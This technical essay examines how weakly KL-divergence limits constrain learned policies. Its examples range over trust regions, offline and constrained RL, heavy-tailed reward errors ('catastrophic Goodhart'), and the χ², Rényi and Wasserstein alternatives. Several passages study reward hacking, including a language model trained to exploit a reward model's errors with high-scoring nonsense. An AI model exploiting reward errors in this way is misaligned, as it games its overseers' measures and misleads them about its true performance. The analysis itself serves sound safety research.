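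If the KL divergence averages δ nats over the reference policy's states, Pinsker's inequality turns the limit into γ/(1−γ) × √(δ/2).

The last conversion uses an exact identity, in which J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start and A is the advantage under the reference policy:

J(π) − J(π_ref) = 1/(1−γ) × E_{s∼d^π, a∼π}[ A(s, a) ].

A developer cannot compute the right-hand side in advance, because it averages over states that the new policy would visit. The usual substitute, called the surrogate, averages over the reference policy's states instead. The substitution causes an error of at most 2M/(1−γ) times the shift in states, where M is the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. Putting the pieces together, Achiam and colleagues obtain

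J(π) − J(π_ref) ≥ surrogate − 2γM/(1−γ)² × √(δ/2).

The horizon enters twice, once because disagreements change later states and once because the agent collects rewards in all of those states.

### The numbers at 0.01 nats

With γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per state, the upper bound on the total variation distance between the policies' state distributions is 99 × 0.0707, or about 7. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require a divergence of about 0.000002 nats per state.

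Part of this weakness arises because the standard derivation applies Pinsker's inequality, which takes a square root, at every decision and then adds up the results. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, represents discounting as a probability 1−γ that the episode ends after each decision, so the occupancy measure is the distribution of the final state and action. At γ = 0.99, an average of 99 actions come before the final state, and their KL divergences add up to 0.99 nats. Applying Pinsker's inequality once to this total limits the shift in the occupancy measure to 0.70.

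| γ | Limit on state shift at 0.01 nats, standard route | Same limit, whole-path route | Nats per state for a limit of 0.1, standard route | Same, whole-path route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.00006 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.995 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |

The whole-path route requires forward KL to be averaged over the states the reference policy visits, and reverse KL over the states the learned policy visits. An offline learner never observes the learned policy's states.

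Even the tighter limit of 0.70 allows a large change, and a simple example reaches about half of it. Suppose there is one state that the agent cannot leave. At each decision before the agent enters it, the reference policy enters with probability 0.1% and the learned policy with probability 0.8%. The reverse KL is just under 0.01 nats wherever the agent still has a choice. At γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in that state rises from 9% under the reference policy to 44% under the learned policy.

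The guarantee on return is weaker still. At γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the correction that Achiam and colleagues subtract from the surrogate is 1,400 M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ in return by more than 100. The inequality is therefore informative only if M is below about 0.07, and M is a maximum over all states, including those never visited.

### Trust regions

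Engineers have used these inequalities most where the reference is the previous iterate. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C × max_s KL(π_old(·|s)‖π(·|s)), with C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)².

L(π) is the old policy's return plus the surrogate gain, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. When π equals π_old, the right-hand side equals the old policy's true return. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above this value therefore has a higher true return than the old policy, so an algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every round would never reduce the true return.

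Such an algorithm would barely change the policy at each update. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 A_max, so an update of 0.01 nats in every state incurs a penalty of 396 A_max, while the surrogate gain is at most about 14 A_max. The penalty exceeds any possible gain for updates larger than about 0.000013 nats.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), departs from the theorem in several ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of 0.01 nats, which takes the place of the unknown constant C. It uses the average divergence over states instead of the maximum because, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also points out, it is unclear how to compute the maximum. It also estimates the advantages from samples without accounting for estimation error.

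TRPO still learned every task on simulated robots that swim, hop and walk. A closely related method with a fixed penalty weight did well on the two easier problems but never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum-divergence version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the averaged version.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, a simpler successor. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and gives no further credit once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Raising an action's probability from 5% to more than 6% then earns no extra credit in that round. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) rightly describes this limit as heuristic, because clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not stop the ratio from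 leaving the range. In the PPO paper, clipping performed better than a KL penalty that doubled β when the measured divergence exceeded 1.5 times a target and halved β when the divergence fell below two thirds of the target.

### Moving and fixed references

A trust region limits the size of each update but not their sum. Suppose a policy draws doses from a bell curve of fixed width. An update of 0.01 nats can move the centre by 0.14 standard deviations. Schulman and colleagues ran 200 updates in their robot experiments. If every update moved the centre in the same direction, the policy would end 28 standard deviations from its starting point, with a divergence of 400 nats. The divergences of the 200 updates add up to only 2 nats, so a log of small updates is a poor guide to total drift.

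When the reference is a fixed behaviour policy, the same limit covers the whole of training. At 0.01 nats, the learned policy's mean dose could never be more than 0.14 standard deviations from the clinicians' average, however long training lasted.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) considered using the trust-region inequality with the behaviour policy as the reference, but decided against it because, they argue, the constraint would restrict the learner too much. Online learners avoid this problem by replacing the reference at every iteration. They add that matching the next action may not keep the surrogate accurate in long tasks. They instead correct the surrogate by estimating how much more or less often the learned policy would visit each state than the behaviour policy did.

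They show that this correction amounts to a penalty that is strong in states the learned policy would rarely visit and weak in states it would visit often. They present the often-visited states as ones where the learner can be confident. But if the learned policy would visit a state ten times as often as the clinicians did, the records contain little data on that state relative to how much the policy relies on it. The method therefore depends on accurate estimates of both the visit ratio and the clinicians' values.

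### Why vacuous guarantees coexist with good results

The inequalities assume that every disagreement between the policies moves the agent permanently into states the behaviour policy would not have reached, and that the surrogate's error there is as large as possible. In many systems the consequences are milder. If a controller raises an infusion slightly more than a clinician would have, the next reading reflects the higher dose and the controller can correct it. If actions have no effect on later states, the distribution of states does not shift, however much the policies diverge.

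Small steps can also be justified without the constant C. Schulman and colleagues note that the surrogate and the true return have the same slope at the old policy, so a sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate also improves the return. Theory is needed only to determine how small the step must be, which developers can also find by trial.

They can do so online because a bad step shows up in the next batch of returns, and the learner estimates its next surrogate in the states it now visits. TRPO also checks each proposed update against the sampled data and shrinks it if necessary. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined its performance, even with the same KL target of 0.01 nats.

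The case for trust regions rests on experiments in which researchers could run the policy and measure its returns. An offline controller may also operate in a system that tolerates its errors, but its developers cannot collect new returns to check. If the bound is vacuous, they still do not know whether the controller will perform well.

### Faster learning from the curvature of the penalty

Theorists have recently found that KL regularisation can also reduce how much data a learner needs. Without regularisation, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best return usually grows as 1/ε². With a KL penalty, it can grow as 1/ε. Reducing the error tenfold would then take ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

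This is because, in a single state, a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is exactly β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the closed-form solution. If the estimated rewards are wrong by about e, the logarithms of the learned probabilities are wrong by about e/β. For small errors, KL grows with the square of the error in these logarithms, so the shortfall is roughly e²/(2β). With n records, e shrinks as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. A learner without the penalty picks the action with the highest estimated reward and can lose an amount proportional to e.

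Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out the rate for problems with a single decision and no later consequences. With S situations and A actions, the required number of records is of the order of

S·A·C / (ε × max(ε, β)),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that one algorithm achieves this rate and that no algorithm can do substantially better. Theirs is pessimistic: it subtracts a margin from each action's average reward, larger for actions with fewer records, before applying the closed form. With 100 situations, 3 actions and C = 2, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 60,000 records at β = 1 and 6 million when β is no larger than the error.

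Under this formula, the penalty has to be strong relative to the desired accuracy, because the rate returns to 1/ε² once β falls below ε. The data also have to cover the actions π* takes. C measures this coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of an action's probability under π* to its probability under the policy that collected the data. Weakening the penalty also tends to raise C, because π* then moves further from the data.

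Both conditions become more demanding when decisions affect later states. Hao and colleagues prove a 1/ε rate for Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its value estimates one record at a time. Without pessimism, their guarantee contains the factor exp(H(H+1)/β) for an episode of H decisions. An insulin episode in Frost and Harris's data has about 27 decisions. With H and β both set to 27, the factor exceeds a trillion. Adding pessimism removes the exponential and leaves a factor of H⁷, or about 10 billion.

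Liu reduces the horizon dependence to H³, where H is now 1/(1−γ), and shows that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The H³ proof requires β ≥ 1.4H, but Liu also proves a version with H⁴ that holds for any β. At γ = 0.99, H is 100, so the H³ proof requires β to be at least 140. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, and the best penalised policy can change the reference policy's relative odds of two actions by a factor of at most exp(100/140), or about 2. The H³ guarantee therefore covers policies that differ only mildly from the reference at each decision.

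In that range, Liu also needs no separate coverage assumption when the reference policy collected the data, because a policy that close to its reference can take few actions that the reference never takes. Liu shows that under weaker penalties, an estimator without pessimism can lose a constant fraction of the maximum return if many actions are rare in the data.

All of these results measure error on the regularised objective, not on plain reward. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy takes the better one only 1% of the time. At β = 1, the best regularised policy takes it 2.7% of the time. A learner that finds this policy exactly has zero error on the regularised objective, but its expected reward is only 0.027 out of a possible 1.

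A developer who wants to be within ε of the best plain reward can lower β in proportion to ε, so that the penalty reduces reward only slightly. Substituting this β into the formula gives the 1/ε² rate again. The faster rate is therefore a reason to expect a learner to find the penalised optimum quickly, but it is no evidence that this optimum is a good policy.

### Safety costs

The inequality for return holds equally well with a cost in place of the reward. Achiam and colleagues used it to build constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an online method for keeping expected costs under a limit during training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those that satisfy two conditions: the surrogate estimate of expected cost stays under the limit d, and the KL divergence from the previous policy stays under δ. They prove that the new policy's true expected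 cost is then at most

d + √(2δ) γM_C/(1−γ)²,

where M_C is the counterpart of M for costs.

The CPO experiments used γ = 0.995 and a KL limit of 0.01 nats per update. With these values, the guarantee allows cost to exceed its limit by about 5,600 M_C. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, and the experiments' cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. As with TRPO, the evidence that CPO works is experimental. In some tasks, simulated agents were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. In others, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit on all five combinations of agent and task. A standard alternative, which gradually adjusts a weight on cost, often exceeded the limit during training.

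In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues added a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, rather than relying on the inequality for a margin of safety. They also tried fixed weights on cost. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same inequality to an update step that does not take cost into account, so only closeness to the previous policy limits the rise in cost. With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01 nats, the inequality allows expected cost to rise by up to about 1,500 times the largest expected cost advantage.

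### A KL penalty in constrained offline learning

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a cost limit with a penalty for departing from a fixed behaviour policy. Its method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions. It then trains a simpler Gaussian policy with a reverse KL penalty for departing from the diffusion model, so that the Gaussian policy can choose actions without slow denoising.

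DRCORL switches its training objective according to how the estimated cost compares with the limit. It maximises reward when the estimate is well below the limit and reduces cost when it is well above. Near the limit, it combines the reward and cost gradients, removing from each any component that opposes the other. Guo and colleagues estimate cost with several networks and add a margin that grows as their estimates diverge, because an underestimate could make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

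They prove that if the KL divergence is at most δ in both directions in every state, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

(c_max + γM_b) √(2δ) / (1−γ)².

Here c_max is the largest cost of a single step and M_b is the behaviour policy's largest expected cost advantage relative to the learned policy. The paper interprets the bound as a guarantee that the learned policy is at least as safe as the behaviour policy, but the bound is too loose to support this. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, it permits an excess cost of at least 1,400, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The paper's separate convergence proof omits the KL term for simplicity, so it does not show what the penalty contributes.

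The benchmark results are more informative. The table gives each method's return, then its cost. Returns are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the dataset, and costs are scaled so that 1 or less meets the limit.

| Simulated robot | Imitation of all the data | BEAR with a cost multiplier | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 4.36 | −1.01 / 0.00 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
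| Half-cheetah | 0.98 / 19.04 | 0.95 / 104.45 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.26 / 124.05 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker | 0.78 / 5.38 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with six other methods, and only DRCORL met the cost limit on all four robots. CPQ, which assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, met it on three, but its return was very low on two of those. Another method had a slightly higher return and a lower cost than DRCORL on the walker, but it exceeded the limit on the other three robots.

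In the imitation column, which reflects the behaviour policy, a controller that only copied the records incurred costs 4 to 19 times the limit. DRCORL became safe by using its cost estimates to decide where to depart from the recorded behaviour, and this lowered its return somewhat on every robot. The penalty may have helped by keeping the policy to actions for which those estimates were reliable. The main experiments do not show how much it helped, because they vary the cost limit and the penalty's schedule but never remove the penalty. BEAR also limits divergence from the behaviour policy, but its costs reached more than 100 times the limit on two robots.

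Such a limit applies only to an average. If the limit is an average of one low glucose reading per patient across 100 patients, a controller can meet it by causing one low reading in each patient or 100 in a single patient. Closeness to a reference policy with a low expected cost limits, at best, the learned policy's expected cost, not how that cost is distributed across patients or how severe the worst case is.

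Staying close to an unsafe reference policy also limits how much safer the new policy can be. The inequality of Achiam and colleagues has a matching lower bound, so when the divergence is small enough for the bounds to be informative, a policy close to one with a high safety cost must also have a high safety cost. Suppose the recorded clinicians give a harmful dose in 30% of cases in some state. A controller within 0.01 nats of them can reduce that share only to about 24%, while eliminating the dose takes 0.36 nats. A developer who enforced the 0.01-nat limit for safety would therefore require the controller to keep most of the harmful doses, unless the reference were instead a policy designed to be safe.

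## What a small KL divergence permits: rare actions and distances between actions

The first step in deriving each of the guarantees on return and cost is to show that a small divergence implies small differences in action probabilities. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, no action's probability can change by more than about 0.07. A change of that size may matter little for an action that clinicians take half the time, but even a much smaller change can make a dose that they give once in a million decisions many times more likely.

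### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose that clinicians in some state give a dangerous dose with probability 0.000001, and that a learned controller gives it with probability 0.01 and scales down all other actions in proportion. The reverse KL is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The controller gives the dose 10,000 times as often as the clinicians do, yet the divergence is only half that of the controller in the first insulin example, which stopped the infusion four times as often as the clinicians. Over 376,310 such decisions, the size of Frost and Harris's dataset, the clinicians would probably never give the dose and the controller would give it about 3,800 times.

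The χ² divergence gives a very different figure for the same change. It is

χ²(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a)²/q(a) − 1,

which here comes to about 100. Where KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, χ² averages the ratio itself, minus one. The dose's ratio is 10,000, so it enters the KL average as 9.2 and the χ² average as 9,999, each weighted by 0.01. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, plot both penalties against the logarithm of the ratio. As the logarithm increases, the KL penalty grows linearly and the χ² penalty grows exponentially.

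| Probability under the reference | Probability under the learned policy | Reverse KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.151 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 0.220 | 100,000,000 |

For small changes to the probabilities of common actions, the χ² divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so a χ² limit of 0.02 is roughly as strict as a KL limit of 0.01 nats. For rare actions, the χ² limit is much stricter. The KL limit allows the probability of a one-in-a-million action to rise to about 0.16%, compared with about 0.014% under the χ² limit. For a one-in-a-billion action, the corresponding figures are 0.08% and about 0.00045%.

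Averaging the divergence over states can hide even larger changes. Suppose that in one state a controller always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability one in a million. The divergence in that state is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the state has a weight of one in a thousand in the average, it contributes only 0.014 nats. A developer who looked only at the average could not distinguish this controller from one that made slight adjustments in every state.

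### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Training makes a rare action more common only if the action earns a high reward. A proxy reward can be high by mistake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, which developers fit to people's judgements of a language model's answers. They then train the language model to score highly on it, usually with a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the penalty can make up for errors in the reward model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

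The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly the probability that X exceeds t falls as t grows. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

Their first theorem states that if the reference distribution of reward is heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of answers with reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these answers is worth more than t, together they add at least about c to the average reward.

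Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2. Raising the probability of exceeding t to 10/t has these effects:

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | New average reward | Reverse KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 22 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 22 | 0.01 | 100 |
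| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 22 | 0.00015 | 100 |

The average reward rises elevenfold in every row, but the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. In the lower rows, the new policy exploits the error less often but gains more each time. A larger c gives a higher average and adds little to the divergence. With c = 1,000 and t = 100 million, the average is about 2,000 and the divergence is 0.0002 nats.

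The same construction fails when the reward has a light tail. If the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising that probability to 10/t requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at t = 10,000, and increasing t further does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed reward distribution, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain in that average goes to zero as the divergence does.

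If the true value V is light-tailed, this second result applies to it, so a policy with almost no divergence can hardly have a higher average true value than the reference policy. If errors also make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, such a policy can still have unlimited proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the proof also needs a policy that produces the required distribution over whole answers. Such a policy exists because each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. The construction multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then calculates the next-token probabilities from the resulting distribution.

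### When the penalty suffices

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best penalised policy reaches arbitrarily high true value as β falls toward zero. Optimising the proxy more strongly then also produces better answers.

The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist close to the reference, but not that training will find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective has no best policy at any β, because the normalising factor Z in the closed form is infinite. Kwa and colleagues expect that training is then more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to settle on a policy with almost no divergence. They think these increases might still bring some true benefit.

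Kwa and colleagues are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Under such a cap, a model could improve its ordinary answers, exploit the reward error more often, or exploit it more severely. More severe exploits raise the proxy reward, and the model can stay within the cap by making its ordinary answers a little worse. That trade is worthwhile once exploits supply most of the reward, so they think the true benefit would probably end up near zero.

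Independence between the errors and the true value is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that training too hard against a reward model eventually lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, so they suspect that dependence explains the earlier result. They give an example in which errors are unbiased and light-tailed but occur only in answers of middling quality, with a true value V between −1 and 1. If developers keep only the answers with the highest proxy scores, almost all of them are middling answers whose errors raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0. The correct limit is 1, which is still far from the unlimited improvement that independent errors would allow.

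*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that even a bounded reward can mislead a KL-penalised policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with both. For example, a reference policy might give two answers equally often, where people accept the first 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time. A spurious feature, such as length, scores 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second. With weights of 0.5 each, the rewards are 0.45 and 0.80. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the second answer 67% of the time, and acceptance falls from 75% to 70% at a divergence of only 0.06 nats.

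### The tails of reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Random samples contain few extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas catastrophic Goodhart involves a large gain in reward at a small divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so they could not rule out heavier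 tails elsewhere.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found heavy tails by training a small language model to exploit a larger reward model. The reward model received the tokens of each response without the prompt. An attack of this kind can produce nonsense that still scores highly. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the policy moved away from its reference, the score from the attacked model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

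So a reward can have a light tail among ordinary answers and still have a heavy tail once a policy is optimised against it. But the setup made exploitation unusually easy, because the responses did not have to make sense or answer the prompt, so the result does not show how often this happens in normal training.

### Stronger penalties on large ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order α, which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and penalises large probability ratios more as α increases. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). For the one-in-a-million dose, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats, while KL is 0.082 nats.

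A limit on the Rényi divergence also changes the form of the best policy. A KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward. A Rényi limit of order 2 instead uses a factor proportional to r − t for actions with reward above some threshold t, and zero for the rest, even those the reference policy takes often. At β = 1, the KL factor for an action with reward 10 is about 8,100 times the factor for an action with reward 1. At t = 0, the order-2 factor is only ten times as large.

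Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the expected reward finite when the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not the 1/t² tail in the table above. For that tail, χ² stays near 100 while KL approaches zero, so this exploit is much easier to detect with χ². A limit on χ² still cannot bound the expected reward, because the reward's variance is infinite and a more elaborate policy could spread its exploits over many thresholds.

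Their experiments support the stronger penalties. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves their order but exaggerates extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The attack experiment showed the same pattern at orders 2 and 4. But the comparison used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty overall, which may explain some of the stability.

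Laidlaw and colleagues connect χ² to the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

Each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² divergence is between the two policies' occupancy measures. At r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 with a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.75. With a χ² of 100, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 6. KL alone cannot give a similar bound, because the proxy gain can be enormous even when KL is close to zero. In the experiments, which mostly applied the penalties to occupancy, χ² tended to do as well as KL or better.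 Developers have to estimate r because they cannot observe the true reward directly.

Another option is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. With the ordinary reward model, the policy did much better when trained with a KL penalty than without one, so the penalty helps against common errors. With the pessimistic model, the policy did better when trained without the penalty.

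Clipping rewards to a fixed range would also remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce new errors. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit.

### Near and distant actions

KL also does not depend on how far apart actions are. Suppose clinicians at a certain reading give 2 units of insulin with probability 0.98, 3 units with probability 0.01 and 20 units with probability 0.01. One controller shifts 5% of its decisions from 2 units to 3, and another shifts 5% from 2 units to 20. Both have a KL divergence of 0.059 nats, because KL depends only on the probabilities, not on which doses they belong to. Their χ² divergences are also equal.

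For continuous actions, KL measures distance in units of the reference policy's own spread. If two policies draw from Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, the divergence in either direction is

KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²).

Suppose one driver steers consistently, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01 radians in the steering-wheel angle. A learned policy that turns the wheel 0.05 radians further (about 3 degrees) has a KL divergence of 12.5 nats from that driver's behaviour. A second driver is erratic, with σ = 1 radian, and a policy that turns the wheel 1 radian further (about 57 degrees) has a divergence of only 0.5 nats. A developer who judged the two policies by KL would consider the 3-degree change 25 times as serious as the 57-degree one.

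Penalising a departure more heavily where the recorded actions vary little can be reasonable. People may be consistent because precision matters, as when steering through a narrow gap, where a small departure could be serious. But they may also be consistent out of habit, and widely varying records may come from a few careless drivers. For a given spread of actions, the KL penalty is the same whatever the cause.

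The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of each change, because it multiplies each amount of probability by the distance it moves. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two policies, one that always chooses action x and one that always chooses a different action y. The Wasserstein distance between the policies is the distance between x and y, whereas KL is infinite however close the two actions are. For the two drivers, the Wasserstein distances are 0.05 and 1, which reverses the order given by KL.

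The next table compares several measures on the insulin doses, including a controller that gives 2.1 units, a dose that the clinicians never use.

| 5% of decisions move from 2 units to | Reverse KL (nats) | Total variation | Wasserstein distance (units) | Within the reference's support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 20 units | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2.1 units | Infinite | 0.05 | 0.005 | No |

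The Wasserstein column matches what most people would mean by a small change of dose. But designers have to choose how to measure the distance between actions, and Zhu and colleagues stress that a poor choice gives misleading results. For example, stopping an infusion at a dose of 2 and doubling it to 4 are both changes of 2 units, but they may be very different for the patient. A small Wasserstein distance also permits actions that the reference never takes, provided they are near common ones.

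Wasserstein distance can also be slow to compute. According to Zhu and colleagues, exact computation for N samples generally takes time proportional to N³ log N, although a smoothed version needs only about N² per iteration and one-dimensional problems are easy. They also describe trust regions that use Wasserstein distance instead of KL and guarantee that each update improves the policy if the advantages are exact. If the advantage estimates are off by ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. In Wu and colleagues' 2019 comparison, Wasserstein penalties did no better than KL overall, so a more sensible measure of distance does not necessarily produce a better policy.

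The support constraint that Kumar and colleagues recommended does not limit how probable each allowed action can be, so the controller can completely abandon the clinicians' common mistakes. But it can also always choose a dose that clinicians give one time in a million. Developers can exclude such doses by setting a minimum probability, say 1%. They then need reliable estimates of small probabilities, and they also exclude any good action that clinicians rarely take.

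### What KL rules out

KL responds to rare actions, though only weakly. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 51% adds 0.0002 nats to the KL divergence, while raising it from one in a million to about 1% adds 0.082 nats, roughly 400 times as much. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance is a poor safeguard. They prove that when a policy maximises proxy reward within a limit on its total variation distance from a base policy, only actions that are optimal for the proxy can become more probable. If any other action had gained probability, the policy could transfer some of that gain to an optimal action and earn more reward without increasing the distance. The theorem holds even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. This is worrying because developers use such limits when they suspect that optimal behaviour under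 the proxy is bad.

In the earlier example with an overvalued stop action, clinicians stopped the infusion in 1% of cases. A total variation limit of 0.10 would let the controller stop it in 11% of cases. All of the added probability would go to stopping, whereas the KL penalty at β = 2 also made changing the rate slightly more common. If the clinicians never stopped the infusion, the total variation limit would still let the controller stop it in 10% of cases, but any finite KL limit would forbid stopping.

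Cohen and colleagues consider KL the better regulariser for safety because an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. Neither total variation nor Wasserstein distance provides this guarantee. However, the guarantee applies only to actions with a probability of exactly zero under the base policy, and fitted reference models seldom assign zero probability.

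## Similar actions with different consequences

When applied to the choices in a single state, KL divergence, χ² divergence and Wasserstein distance compare the actions and ignore what happens afterwards. The second step in the argument from a small divergence to acceptable behaviour therefore assumes that similar actions lead to similar states, but whether they do depends on the environment.

### An irreversible mistake

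Suppose a delivery robot works beside a ledge and at every step could drive off it, with no way back. The reference policy drives off with probability 0.1% per step and the learned policy with probability 1%. The reverse KL in each state where the robot still has a choice is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats.

Over 100 steps, the chance of a fall is about 10% under the reference policy (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 63% under the learned policy (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

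If the robot could climb back at the next step, it would spend roughly 0.1% of its time below the ledge under the first policy and 1% under the second. Because it can't, it spends an average of 5% of the 100 steps there under the first policy and 37% under the second. The KL divergence between these two distributions of states is 0.50 nats, about 35 times the divergence for a single choice.

A developer could also add up the divergence over the episode. The learned policy makes 63 choices on average before it falls or the episode ends, for a total of 0.89 nats. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, penalising the KL in every visited state is equivalent to penalising the KL between whole trajectories. The total is a better warning than 0.014 nats per step, but it would be just as large if the differences were in choices that don't affect the outcome.

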